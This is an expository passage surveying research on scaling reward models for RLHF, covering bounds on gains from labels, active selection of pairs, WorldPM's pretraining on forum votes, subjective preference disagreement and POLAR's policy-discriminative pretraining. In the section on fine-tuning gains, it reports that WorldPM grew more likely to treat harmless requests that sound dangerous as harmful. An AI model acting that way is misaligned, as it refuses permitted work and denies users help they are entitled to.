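In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues used larger models and measured the trained policies on ordinary benchmarks. They trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy, which wrote four answers per prompt during training. The policy's average score on five benchmarks was 50.7 before reinforcement learning, 52.3 after training with the smaller reward model and 53.5 with the larger one. With 16 answers per prompt, the scores after training were 53.0 and 53.6 respectively. On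 a test of general chat, the smaller reward model produced the better policy, perhaps because the larger one had fitted noise in the preference labels.

Picking the best of N answers with the same reward models improved results much more than training did, so training achieved only part of the improvement the reward models made possible. Most of the improvement from training came early. Later, the reward kept rising while benchmark scores hardly changed. Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter policy.

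Hou and colleagues also trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 math problems. For a given amount of data, including more problems worked better than including more solutions per problem. A formula based only on the number of labels does not account for this difference.

### A limit based on the logarithm of the number of labels

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed the missing formula. It has three main quantities:

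- $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.
- $K$ is the KL budget, the largest average divergence allowed between the trained policy and the starting policy.
- $p$ is the overlap between prompts, the probability that any given answer is relevant to any given prompt. At $p = 1$, a label on any answer is useful for every prompt.

They imagine a large stock of possible answers. The true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The starting policy picks relevant answers without regard to reward, so it gets the average. The gain $\Delta$ over that average can be at most

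$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm, sets the limit, and the proof handles them separately.

When rewards are normally distributed, answers at least $z$ standard deviations above average make up roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$ of what the starting policy produces. A policy that gives only such answers must multiply their probability by about $e^{z^2/2}$, so its KL divergence from the starting policy is about $z^2/2$. A KL budget of $K$ therefore allows $z = \sqrt{2K}$. The formal proof shows that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a limit of this form for any rewards whose extreme values are no more common than a normal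 distribution allows.

The limit from labels follows from counting answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one gives only an average reward in expectation. Even with a perfect reward model, the policy could do no better than choose the best labeled answer. The highest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. Setting $n = 2pM + 1$, where the added one is the option of giving an average answer, gives the formula.

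A policy can get fairly close to this limit. Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair. For example, 10,000 comparisons are enough to rank 141 answers completely, so the policy can choose the best relevant one. For large $M$ and $K$, the gain is at least about 71% of the limit. Noisy labels make little difference when $M$ is large, because each answer is compared with many others and its share of wins becomes a reliable measure of its rank.

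The table shows the limit when $p = 1$ and the KL budget is large enough not to matter. It also shows how large the budget must be and how many answers best-of-N would need to sample to use that budget.

| Comparisons | Limit on the gain | KL budget needed | Answers needed for best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 9.9 | 54,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39σ | 14.5 | 5.4 million |
| 850 million | 6.52σ | 21.3 | 4.6 billion |

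Going from 10,000 to a million comparisons raises the limit by about 21%. Raising it another 21% takes a further 850-fold increase in comparisons. Adding labels raises the limit more when prompts overlap less. At $p = 0.001$, going from 10,000 to a million comparisons raises it by 58%, from 2.47σ to 3.90σ.

The formula also implies that the KL budget, which limits how far to train, should grow roughly as $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

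### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-evaluator experiment with newer models. The gold evaluator was a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3, and the proxies started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy wrote 600 answers, or 300 separate pairs, for each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The researchers increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts.

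They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. For every value of $M$, they found the $N$ at which best-of-$N$ gave the highest gold score. They did not train a policy, but they also approximated the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty by reweighting the answers exponentially by proxy score.

They then fitted the curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to the peak gains. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that a curve explains, for the smallest proxy and best-of-N.

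| Shape of the curve | Clean labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| $M$ | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the larger proxies with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and it did better than the other three shapes in statistical tests.

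The experiment shows convincingly that the gains grew much more slowly than $\sqrt{M}$. The exact shape is less certain, since $\log M$ fits almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two curves differ more at larger scales. If $\log M$ is right, going from 300,000 to 150 million comparisons would bring as much improvement as going from 600 to 300,000 did. If $\sqrt{\log M}$ is right, it would bring about 77% as much. The researchers did not try a curve that levels off at a ceiling, which may be the most natural alternative.

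The experiment also increased the number of prompts along with the number of labels, from two prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so proxies trained on more labels also trained on more varied tasks. Given what Hou and colleagues found about math problems, this variety may account for much of the improvement. Adding labels to a fixed set of prompts might help even less.

### What the proof leaves out

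The proof's assumptions cannot explain the gains in the experiment. Each training answer appeared in only one comparison, so if rewards were independent, as the proof assumes, the labels would identify the winner of each pair but give no reason to prefer one winner to another. The winner of a random pair is on average 0.56σ better than the mean, so the gain could never exceed 0.56σ, however many pairs were labeled. The test prompts were new, so the proxies had no labels for the answers they scored, and under the same assumption the expected gain would be zero.

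The proxies improved anyway because they generalized. Training on a comparison between two programs can improve a reward model's judgments of correctness on thousands of others. The good fit is therefore evidence that gains grow roughly as the formula predicts, but not that they do so for the reason given in the proof.

Aouad and colleagues loosely allow for generalization by describing $p$ as a stylized measure of how well preference data carries over to other prompts. Since $p$ and $M$ appear only as a product, generalizing 100 times better has the same effect as having 100 times as many labels. If pretraining a reward model only raised $p$, the same logarithm would still limit the gains. But a single overlap number poorly describes a model that has learned to recognize false statements and can use that skill on every answer.

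The theory looks very different when rewards share structure. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of 100 known features of an answer. Once a reward model has learned the 100 weights, it can score every answer correctly, including answers that nobody has labeled. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, studied a general version of this case. They assume that the true reward function belongs to a known family and that the starting policy's answers are varied enough to tell the family's members apart. To come within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to

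$$\frac{\log \mathcal{N}}{\beta\,\varepsilon}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every member of the family closely. Once there are enough labels for the formula to apply, 100 times as many cut the remaining shortfall by a factor of about 100. This is far better than a 21% higher limit, although the two results measure different things: distance from the best policy in one case, and total gain in the other. The result also has a large hidden cost, because the number of labels can grow exponentially with the range of the rewards.

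Under this theory, pretraining could help by reducing $\mathcal{N}$. If the starting model already represents correctness and clarity, there are fewer plausible reward functions to distinguish using labels. That may be why supervised fine-tuning made the same labels so much more useful in the Tulu experiments. Real preferences probably fall between the two theories, with some qualities shared by many answers and others specific to one.

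All the proxies in the 2026 experiment were conventional reward models, so their curve already includes the generalization that comes with ordinary pretraining. Repeating the experiment with reward-pretrained proxies would show whether reward pretraining raises the whole curve, makes it steeper or does neither. It would also be useful to extend the curve beyond 300,000 comparisons, since Skywork-Reward-V2 used 26 million, and to test it with human labels and trained policies.

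### Choosing which answers to label

The proof also assumes that developers choose all the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. In practice, they can collect labels during training and use what the reward model has learned so far to choose which pairs to label next. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, did this while training a policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels in place of people.

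For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers. The reward model had 100 small extra networks that each made a separate prediction for every pair of answers, and the method requested a label for the pair on which their predictions differed most. When the task was to classify the sentiment of a comment, the method selected the pair "positive" and "Neutral." rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." After every 64 labels, it updated both the reward model and the policy, so later labels were for the kinds of answers the improved policy gave.

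With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the win rate that the usual procedure reached with 200,000. The usual procedure collected all its labels on the starting policy's answers and then trained the reward model and policy once. This method needed fewer labels partly because it updated continually and partly because it chose informative pairs. The extra networks added less than 5% to the number of parameters.

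Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow, so that a million well-chosen labels would match a billion ordinary ones. To get this figure, they fitted the win rate after $n$ labels with

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

and extended the curve for the usual procedure to 5,000 times as many labels as they had tested. The thousandfold saving is therefore much less certain than the tenfold one. The same simulated judge also supplied the training labels and decided the win rates, so the experiment could not detect answers that please the judge but not people.

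Even the tenfold saving means that the number of labels is a poor measure of how much a reward model can learn from them. Reward pretraining would have to save more than nine tenths of the labels to beat a method that achieves this saving without a large new training stage.

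## Large-scale training on votes from public forums

Readers of sites such as StackExchange and Reddit vote on one another's answers, which produces millions of comparisons at no cost to AI developers. If one answer to a question has 16 votes and another has 6, they form a preference pair in which the first is treated as better. Wikipedia edits can also supply pairs, because when editors undo a change, the text without it is presumably better. These labels are noisy, and the people who produced them wanted something different from what a chatbot's users want. But if the labels teach a model to compare answers in general, it may need far fewer expensive labels afterwards.

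### Preference model pretraining

The idea dates from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which added a stage called preference model pretraining. A model trained first on ordinary text, then on pairs from public sites, and finally on the labels for the task at hand. The middle stage used 5.8 million pairs from StackExchange, 1.4 million from Wikipedia and 1.1 million from Reddit. With only 500 or 5,000 labeled pairs for the final stage, models that had gone through the middle stage were more accurate than models that had not. Anthropic's 2022 reward models all used preference model pretraining.

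Askell and colleagues turned each pair into two simpler ones. If A was better than B, the model learned that A with the tag "good" beats A with the tag "bad", and that B with the tag "bad" beats B with the tag "good". This doubled the data to about 16.6 million pairs, and training on them transferred better to new tasks than training the model to rank A above B directly. This is probably because a detailed ranking learned from one source interferes when the next source ranks things differently, and an experiment with scrambled rankings supported this explanation. Training on the preference loss alone transferred poorly, so they kept some ordinary language modeling in the training.

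The 2021 experiments used small sets of labels and tested each model on the kind of data it had just learned from. They did not show whether the benefit keeps growing with more votes.

### Fifteen million pairs from StackExchange

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *WorldPM*, for Alibaba's Qwen team. To choose a source, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and compared the results with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

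| Training data | Chatbot Arena votes | Objective tests | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| StackExchange, mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

StackExchange clearly outperformed the other sources, probably because its moderators remove empty answers. Surprisingly, training on its mathematics board alone worked about as well as training on the whole site, even for predicting what chatbot users like. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. Another explanation is that the training pairs mostly bring out an ability to judge answers that the starting model already had, in which case the subject of the pairs would hardly matter.

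To build the full dataset, they scored each answer by subtracting downvotes from upvotes, counting the asker's acceptance as one more upvote. Any two answers to the same question with different scores could form a pair. Most questions had only one answer, so they could not form pairs. In one pair, someone asks whether every continuous function on the rational numbers extends to a continuous function on the real numbers. The answer with 16 votes gives a counterexample, while the one with 6 votes begins with "Yes" and then states a condition.

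A gap of one or two votes was nearly as useful for training as a gap of eleven or more, except on RewardBench, where the small gaps gave 79.9% and the large ones 85.2%.

The team also tried discarding pairs on which an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model disagreed with the voters. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% with Quora data, but by only half a point with StackExchange data. They then trained a model only on the pairs with the strongest disagreement. Its RewardBench accuracy was 15.8%, so reversing all its choices would have given 84.2%. Wang and colleagues decided against filtering because they thought these pairs expressed real preferences that differed from the reward model's. But the same result would also be expected if the voters had been wrong, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 team got good results by reversing such labels.

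The final dataset had about 15 million pairs and 30 billion tokens, or 2,000 tokens per pair. By the $6ND$ rule, one pass takes about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.3 × 10²² for a 72-billion-parameter model. The estimate for the smaller model is about the same as that for fine-tuning on Skywork-Reward-V2's 26 million pairs, and less than 1% of that for POLAR's reward pretraining. WorldPM is closer in compute to a very large conventional fine-tuning run than to a second pretraining, and its distinctive feature is its free labels.

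### Which abilities improved with more votes

The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once, and measured the Bradley–Terry loss on twelve test sets as training went on. The sets are of three kinds:

- Adversarial tests pair a good answer with one that looks good but contains a planted error, wanders off topic or leaves something out.
- Objective tests pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, in coding, mathematics, science and following instructions.
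- Subjective tests record which answer somebody liked better. The judges were Chatbot Arena users in one set, trained annotators in another (HelpSteer2) and GPT-4 in the last.

The table shows on how many sets the loss fell as the number of training pairs grew.

| Kind of test | Sets | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Objective | 6 | 0 | 2, weakly | 6 |
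| Subjective | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the adversarial tests, the loss followed a power law at every model size. The largest model reached around 90% accuracy on two of the three sets without training on any labels made for the purpose. The same Qwen2.5 model scored 81% and 83% on those two sets after ordinary fine-tuning on HelpSteer2. This is useful for reinforcement learning because answers that the reward model overrates cause overoptimization.

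Results on the objective tests depended on model size. Training on more votes made the 7-billion-parameter model worse on hard test sets such as GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six test sets. Wang and colleagues call this emergence. In simpler terms, votes can teach a model to prefer correct answers only if it can distinguish them from incorrect ones, and the smaller models often could not. The experiment included no models between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so it does not show where the change happens or whether it is sudden.

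After about 12.6 million pairs, the largest model's training loss dropped sharply as its gradients spiked. The team describes this as a "moment of epiphany" in which the model began to represent preferences in a more general way. This explanation is an untested guess about a single run.

On the subjective tests, losses leveled off early or rose, and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well. The larger model was, however, far better at recognizing correct answers.

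### Style as an explanation

Wang and colleagues think the subjective tests favor a style of answer that WorldPM gradually stops favoring. Longer answers tend to get more votes on StackExchange, so length is the easiest thing for a model to learn. Early in training, the model picked the better answer in 82% of held-out StackExchange pairs where that answer was longer, but in only 57% where it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly constant, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs as the model learned to judge short answers fairly. If a test's judges prefer long answers with many headings, such a model will not seem to improve.

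Some of the judges' choices are hard to defend. In one example from Chatbot Arena, a user asked for a proof or disproof that if $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$, then $a+c$ divides $b+d$. The user preferred a false proof to an answer with a valid counterexample, in which 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9 but 5 does not divide 13. WorldPM scored the false proof −1.84 and the correct answer 0.76, which gives the correct answer a 93% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the test uses the user's choice as the right answer, WorldPM's prediction counts as a confident error.

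To measure the effect of style, the team predicted each test label from a combination of two things:

$$R = \alpha D + \beta^{\top} Z$$

Here $D$ is the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers, and $Z$ contains the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the ones that best fit the test's own labels. This adjusts every reward model's predictions for the judges' taste in style, so any remaining differences between the models come from something other than that taste.

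The correction made a large difference for the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the difference grew with training and model size, as the explanation predicts. The 72-billion-parameter model now did better than the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it was still slightly behind. But training on more votes still brought no improvement. Style also can't explain the results on HelpSteer2, where the curve was just as flat and the correction changed almost nothing. Style seems to have hidden the benefit of a larger model, but it doesn't explain why more data didn't help, which the team calls an open question.

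Fitting $\alpha$ also rules out widening score gaps as the explanation for the missing trend. The gap between a reward model's scores for two responses often widens during training, and a wide gap adds heavily to the Bradley–Terry loss when the judges prefer the lower-scored response. If the judges agree with the model on 65% of pairs, widening every gap from 1 to 3 raises the loss from 0.66 to 1.10, even though the model ranks every pair the same way. Rescaling the gaps by $\alpha$ removes this effect, and the trend was still missing.

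Another experiment shows that scaling on "subjective" evaluations can depend on the wording of the judge's prompt. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each prompt, and WorldPM picked the best. On AlpacaEval, where a language model chooses the best output "from a human perspective", the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM's picks scored highest after only 0.6 million training pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers, they kept improving until 10 million. WorldPM's picks became shorter as training went on, which Arena Hard's instructions favor.

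Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, the model's release page, gives a broader version of the explanation. A subjective verdict averages many qualities, and WorldPM gets better on some and worse on others, so the average does not change. This may well be true, but the team has measured it only for length and formatting.

### Whether people's preferences share one scale

The problem may be the idea of predicting everybody's taste with one score, rather than WorldPM itself. If half of a site's users want detail and the other half want brevity, more training won't let a model predict a vote without knowing who cast it. Liu and colleagues raise the same worry about their Skywork models.

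*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines 10,794 Chatbot Arena votes on creative and everyday prompts that did not call for technical accuracy. Two annotators reread 50 of the pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases. Seven reward models scored from 59% to 84% on RewardBench 2, but all of them predicted between 60% and 69% of the votes. The best predictor of these votes was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which predicts 77% of Arena votes across all kinds of prompts. So people do share a common standard, but it covers much less of what they want from creative writing than from technical answers.

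Jia and colleagues go further, claiming that unified preferences for such prompts do not exist. For each pair, they had GPT-4o write reasons why someone might prefer one answer or the other, then sorted the reasons into two clusters by meaning. The clusters were unrelated to which answers had won. This is weak evidence, because automatic clustering finds the largest difference in a set of texts, which here could easily be the topic. Their training results are more informative. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on most of the votes raised its accuracy from 59.5% to 64.6% on new topics but lowered it from 65.1% to 62.3% on votes involving new kinds of reason. When they told a model which reason to apply, it picked the matching answer about 97% of the time, but this measures how well it follows a stated preference, not how well it predicts a voter's choice.

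Within one community, though, predictions of votes improve with scale. WorldPM's accuracy on held-out StackExchange pairs rose with both data and model size. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, found the same with citations, which they treat as scientists' votes on one another's papers. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and year, but one had many more citations. They trained language models to read the titles and abstracts, reason about them and pick the more cited paper. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked that paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

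| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | After training | After training, papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.3 | 61.9 | 66.3 |
| 7 billion | 50.2 | 76.6 | 68.8 |
| 32 billion | 63.5 | 81.5 | 73.9 |

The training pairs came from papers published through 2024, so the last column tests whether the models can judge newer work. They can, though the larger ones lose some accuracy. Larger models still predict the community's judgment better, even though which papers deserve attention is at least partly a matter of taste.

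Other work suggests that the type of reward model matters too. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on preferences between pieces of writing after removing differences in objective quality. Conventional reward models were right 52.7% of the time, barely above chance, and those with 27 billion parameters did worse than those with 7 billion. Generative reward models that reasoned first reached 81.8%, which shows that the preferences had a pattern the conventional models missed.

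The evidence only partly fits each explanation. Members of one community agree enough for scaling to work, but preferences differ between communities. Adding StackExchange votes therefore makes a model better at predicting how StackExchange users vote, but improves its predictions for other groups only where they share those users' preferences. These shared preferences seem to be mostly about errors. One remedy would be to keep the communities separate, as *PrefPalette* (2025) does with 10,000 pairs from each of 680 Reddit communities. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators have no preference between two answers until they are asked to choose. Their labels would then contain nothing to learn, which may limit any method.

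### Gains after fine-tuning

WorldPM is meant as a starting point for fine-tuning, so its flat curves on subjective tests would matter less if it made later labels more useful. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with and without WorldPM training first, on three public preference sets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and RLHFlow (about 800,000). Each comparison used the same starting model and labels. The table shows how many percentage points WorldPM added on average, after correcting for style. It leaves out one subjective test on which every model scored above 96%.

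| Kind of test | Model size | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (8 tests) | 7 billion | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Objective (8 tests) | 72 billion | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Adversarial (3 tests) | 7 billion | +4.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Adversarial (3 tests) | 72 billion | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective (2 tests) | 7 billion | +2.2 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Subjective (2 tests) | 72 billion | +1.3 | +1.9 | +1.2 |

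The gains are largest with few labels and mostly shrink as labels are added. At 72 billion parameters and 800,000 pairs, almost the only remaining gain is a small one on the subjective tests, the one area where WorldPM had shown no trend. Individual results vary a lot. With 7,000 pairs, accuracy on one coding test rose from 60.8% to 69.3%. Safety results were mixed for the larger model, and WorldPM had become more likely to treat harmless requests that sound dangerous as harmful.

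As a rough estimate, these figures suggest that WorldPM could reduce the number of labels needed by more than nine tenths, comparable to what Asghari and colleagues achieved by choosing informative pairs. On the objective tests, the 72-billion-parameter model averaged 74.9% with WorldPM and 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, compared with 72.2% without WorldPM and 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. But trained annotators labeled HelpSteer2 with care, so its pairs may be more useful for training than UltraFeedback's. And 800,000 pairs without WorldPM gave a higher average of 78.1%.

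Most of the benefit came early in training. The 72-billion-parameter model trained on 5 million forum pairs already gave substantial gains after fine-tuning. Continuing to 15 million pairs helped most consistently on objective tests, while results on subjective tests fluctuated.

The Qwen team also used WorldPM in reinforcement learning. They trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the company's preference data, one of them starting from WorldPM, and used each to train a copy of the policy QwQ-32B. An AI judge then scored the two trained policies on internal tests modeled on Arena Hard.

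| Internal test | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 56.6 | 64.5 |
| Following instructions | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| Mathematics | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| Open questions | 70.3 | 71.4 |

The gains were smaller on public tests, where the Arena Hard score rose from 91.1 to 93.1 and the AlpacaEval score from 90.9 to 91.0. These results come from one pair of runs, and the reward model without WorldPM got no other training in place of the 15 million forum pairs. The comparison therefore shows that the extra stage helped, but not that votes were the best use of the compute.

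For subjective tasks, which verifiers cannot check, Wang and colleagues recommend better annotation over more votes. Their result on creative writing, a task with no right answer, is more encouraging. The gain of 4.6 points suggests that a reward model can become more useful for training a policy even when its loss on subjective labels does not fall, provided the AI judge's preferences in writing are a reasonable guide to people's.

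## Training a reward model to tell language models apart

Votes on public forums are free for AI developers, but their number is limited and they reflect the voters' tastes. Dou and colleagues, at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, wanted a training signal that could grow almost without limit and would not favor anyone's taste. Their method, Policy Discriminative Learning (POLAR), pretrains a reward model to recognize whether two pieces of text came from the same language model, then teaches it what people prefer.

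Dou and colleagues object to starting with preferences. They argue that every standard of quality has an opposite, so a reward model that has learned one standard is badly placed to learn the other. Language models avoid this problem because predicting the next token exercises many skills without favoring any particular use of them. Dou and colleagues think that learning to tell language models apart could do the same for reward models. The connection between this task and reward is not obvious, and their explanation of it starts from the mathematics of reinforcement learning.

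### From the optimal policy to a comparison of two models

Under a KL penalty, the best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's probability under the starting policy $\pi_0$ by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Solving for the reward gives the identity that Christian and colleagues used to compare Gemma with Llama:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

Apart from a constant for each prompt, the reward depends only on how much more often the target policy gives an answer than the starting policy does. The derivation is exact up to this point, and every reward defines a target policy and vice versa.

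A developer usually can't compute the ratio, because the target is an ideal assistant that nobody has built. What the developer may have is a few examples of what such an assistant would write, from people or from a stronger model. Dou and colleagues therefore look for a reward that needs only examples. They take the average of the reward over the target policy's answers and leave out the constant, which gives

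$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

This is the KL divergence between the two policies, multiplied by $\beta$, and it is zero when they are identical. This observation motivates the method, which replaces the log ratio with a learned measure of how close two policies are. The reward model takes one answer from each policy as input and gives the policy in training a higher score the closer it seems to be to the target policy.

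The step from this equation to POLAR's reward is a heuristic. The KL divergence compares two whole policies, while reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and many different sets of scores have the same average. POLAR also reverses the sign, since its reward grows as the policies come together, while the average reward in the equation grows as they move apart. Finally, POLAR's score depends only on the prompt, the example and the answer, and omits the starting policy, which the exact reward divides by.

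*PoEM* (2026) predicts the result of reinforcement learning without running it, and its setup fits the identity more closely than POLAR's. Its policies all come from one starting model, with different rewards but the same penalty strength. Under those conditions, the log ratio between a fully trained policy and the starting model recovers that policy's reward, up to a constant. POLAR learns from models with different architectures and pretraining data, so no single reward separates them from a common starting point.

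The heuristic is that an answer is good if it could have come from the same source as an answer already known to be good. This is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the formula for the optimal policy, so it needs support from empirical results.

### Pretraining on text from 184 models

Each training example begins with text from an ordinary pretraining corpus. Dou and colleagues keep only the first 1 to 1,024 tokens and pick two language models at random. One model continues this opening twice, and the other continues it once. Each continuation is at most 4,096 tokens long.

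Call the pair from the same model $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the other model's continuation $b$. The reward model gets $a_1$ as the reference and should score $a_2$ above $b$. The loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2) - r(x,a_1,b)\big)\Big]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, except that the label comes from knowing which model wrote what instead of from a judge. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If the reward model scores $a_2$ two points above $b$, the loss for that example is 0.13.

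Like a conventional reward model, the network is an ordinary language model with a linear head, but its input is longer. In the first version of the paper by Dou and colleagues, the input contains, in order, the prompt, the reference, a separator, the prompt again, the candidate answer and a closing marker. The head turns the network's internal state at that marker into a score.

The pool of models has 184 members:

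- 53 are finished base models, which have had ordinary pretraining but no training to chat. They have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and include members of the Llama, Qwen, Yi, DeepSeek and Gemma families.
- 78 are checkpoints that the developers saved while pretraining a single base model, InternLM3 with 8 billion parameters.
- 53 are chat models, which answer human instructions instead of continuing text.

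The checkpoints may do more than add variety, which is the reason Dou and colleagues give for including them. Two checkpoints of one model share an architecture and a data source and differ mainly in how much they have learned, so telling them apart is closer to telling worse text from better text than telling Llama from Qwen is. If each draw is uniform among the 131 base models and checkpoints, about 35% of the examples compare two checkpoints. Dou and colleagues did not test the checkpoints' effect separately.

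When generating text, some models repeated the same passage over and over. Dou and colleagues cut the repetition short but left enough to show that the model tends to loop, since that is a real difference between models. They also had to choose how much randomness to allow in sampling, because too little made the models' continuations too similar and too much distorted each model's character. They settled on a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the models' probabilities unchanged, and excluded the least likely tokens.

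The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of this text, and a 1.8-billion-parameter version was trained on 0.94 trillion. Chat models wrote only about 1% of the larger model's text (0.04 trillion tokens). Nearly all of the pretraining therefore covers how base models continue web pages and books, while the finished reward model scores answers to instructions. In the Tulu experiments, an extra stage helped when it resembled the judgments the reward model would later make, so a larger share of chat text might have been worth trying.

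Three of the four policies that Dou and colleagues later trained with POLAR were also in the pool: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion. The reward model had been trained on text from these models before scoring them, which may have helped it. The models that wrote the references in those experiments, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were not in the pool.

The team also found that the best learning rate hardly changed with the starting model's number of parameters, but doubling the amount of ordinary pretraining lowered it by about 37%. A model with more pretraining apparently needs smaller updates, perhaps because large ones could undo more of what it has learned.

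### What the pretraining loss teaches

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) lets us work out what a perfect score under this loss would be. It analyzes networks that learn to pick out one matching sample from among random ones. The best such network computes how likely the sample is given the context, divided by how likely it is in general. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of random samples.

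POLAR's pretraining is the case with one matching sample and one other. For a prompt $x$, a reference $a$ and a candidate $y$, the best possible score is therefore

$$r(x,a,y) = \log\frac{P(y\mid x,\ \text{same author as } a)}{P(y\mid x,\ \text{another author})} + c(x,a)$$

where $c(x,a)$ is any number that does not depend on the candidate. The author of the reference is unknown, so the top of the fraction averages over all the models that could have written it, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

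A reference is useful in pretraining to the extent that it identifies the model that wrote it. Suppose one model in the pool would write a continuation with probability 0.02, and the others would write it with probability 0.001 on average. If the reference leaves no doubt that this model wrote it, the ratio is 20 and the logarithm is 3.0. If there is an even chance that this model wrote the reference, the ratio is about 10.5 and the logarithm is 2.4. If the reference is a single word that any model might have written, the ratio is close to 1 and the logarithm is near zero.

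So the ideal score, like the exact reward, is a log ratio of two policies, but its denominator is roughly the average of the pool instead of the starting policy. Reinforcement learning with this score would reproduce the reference's likely author only if the starting policy matched the pool's average and $\beta$ were 1. With a smaller $\beta$, the trained policy would exaggerate whatever distinguishes that author from the average model.

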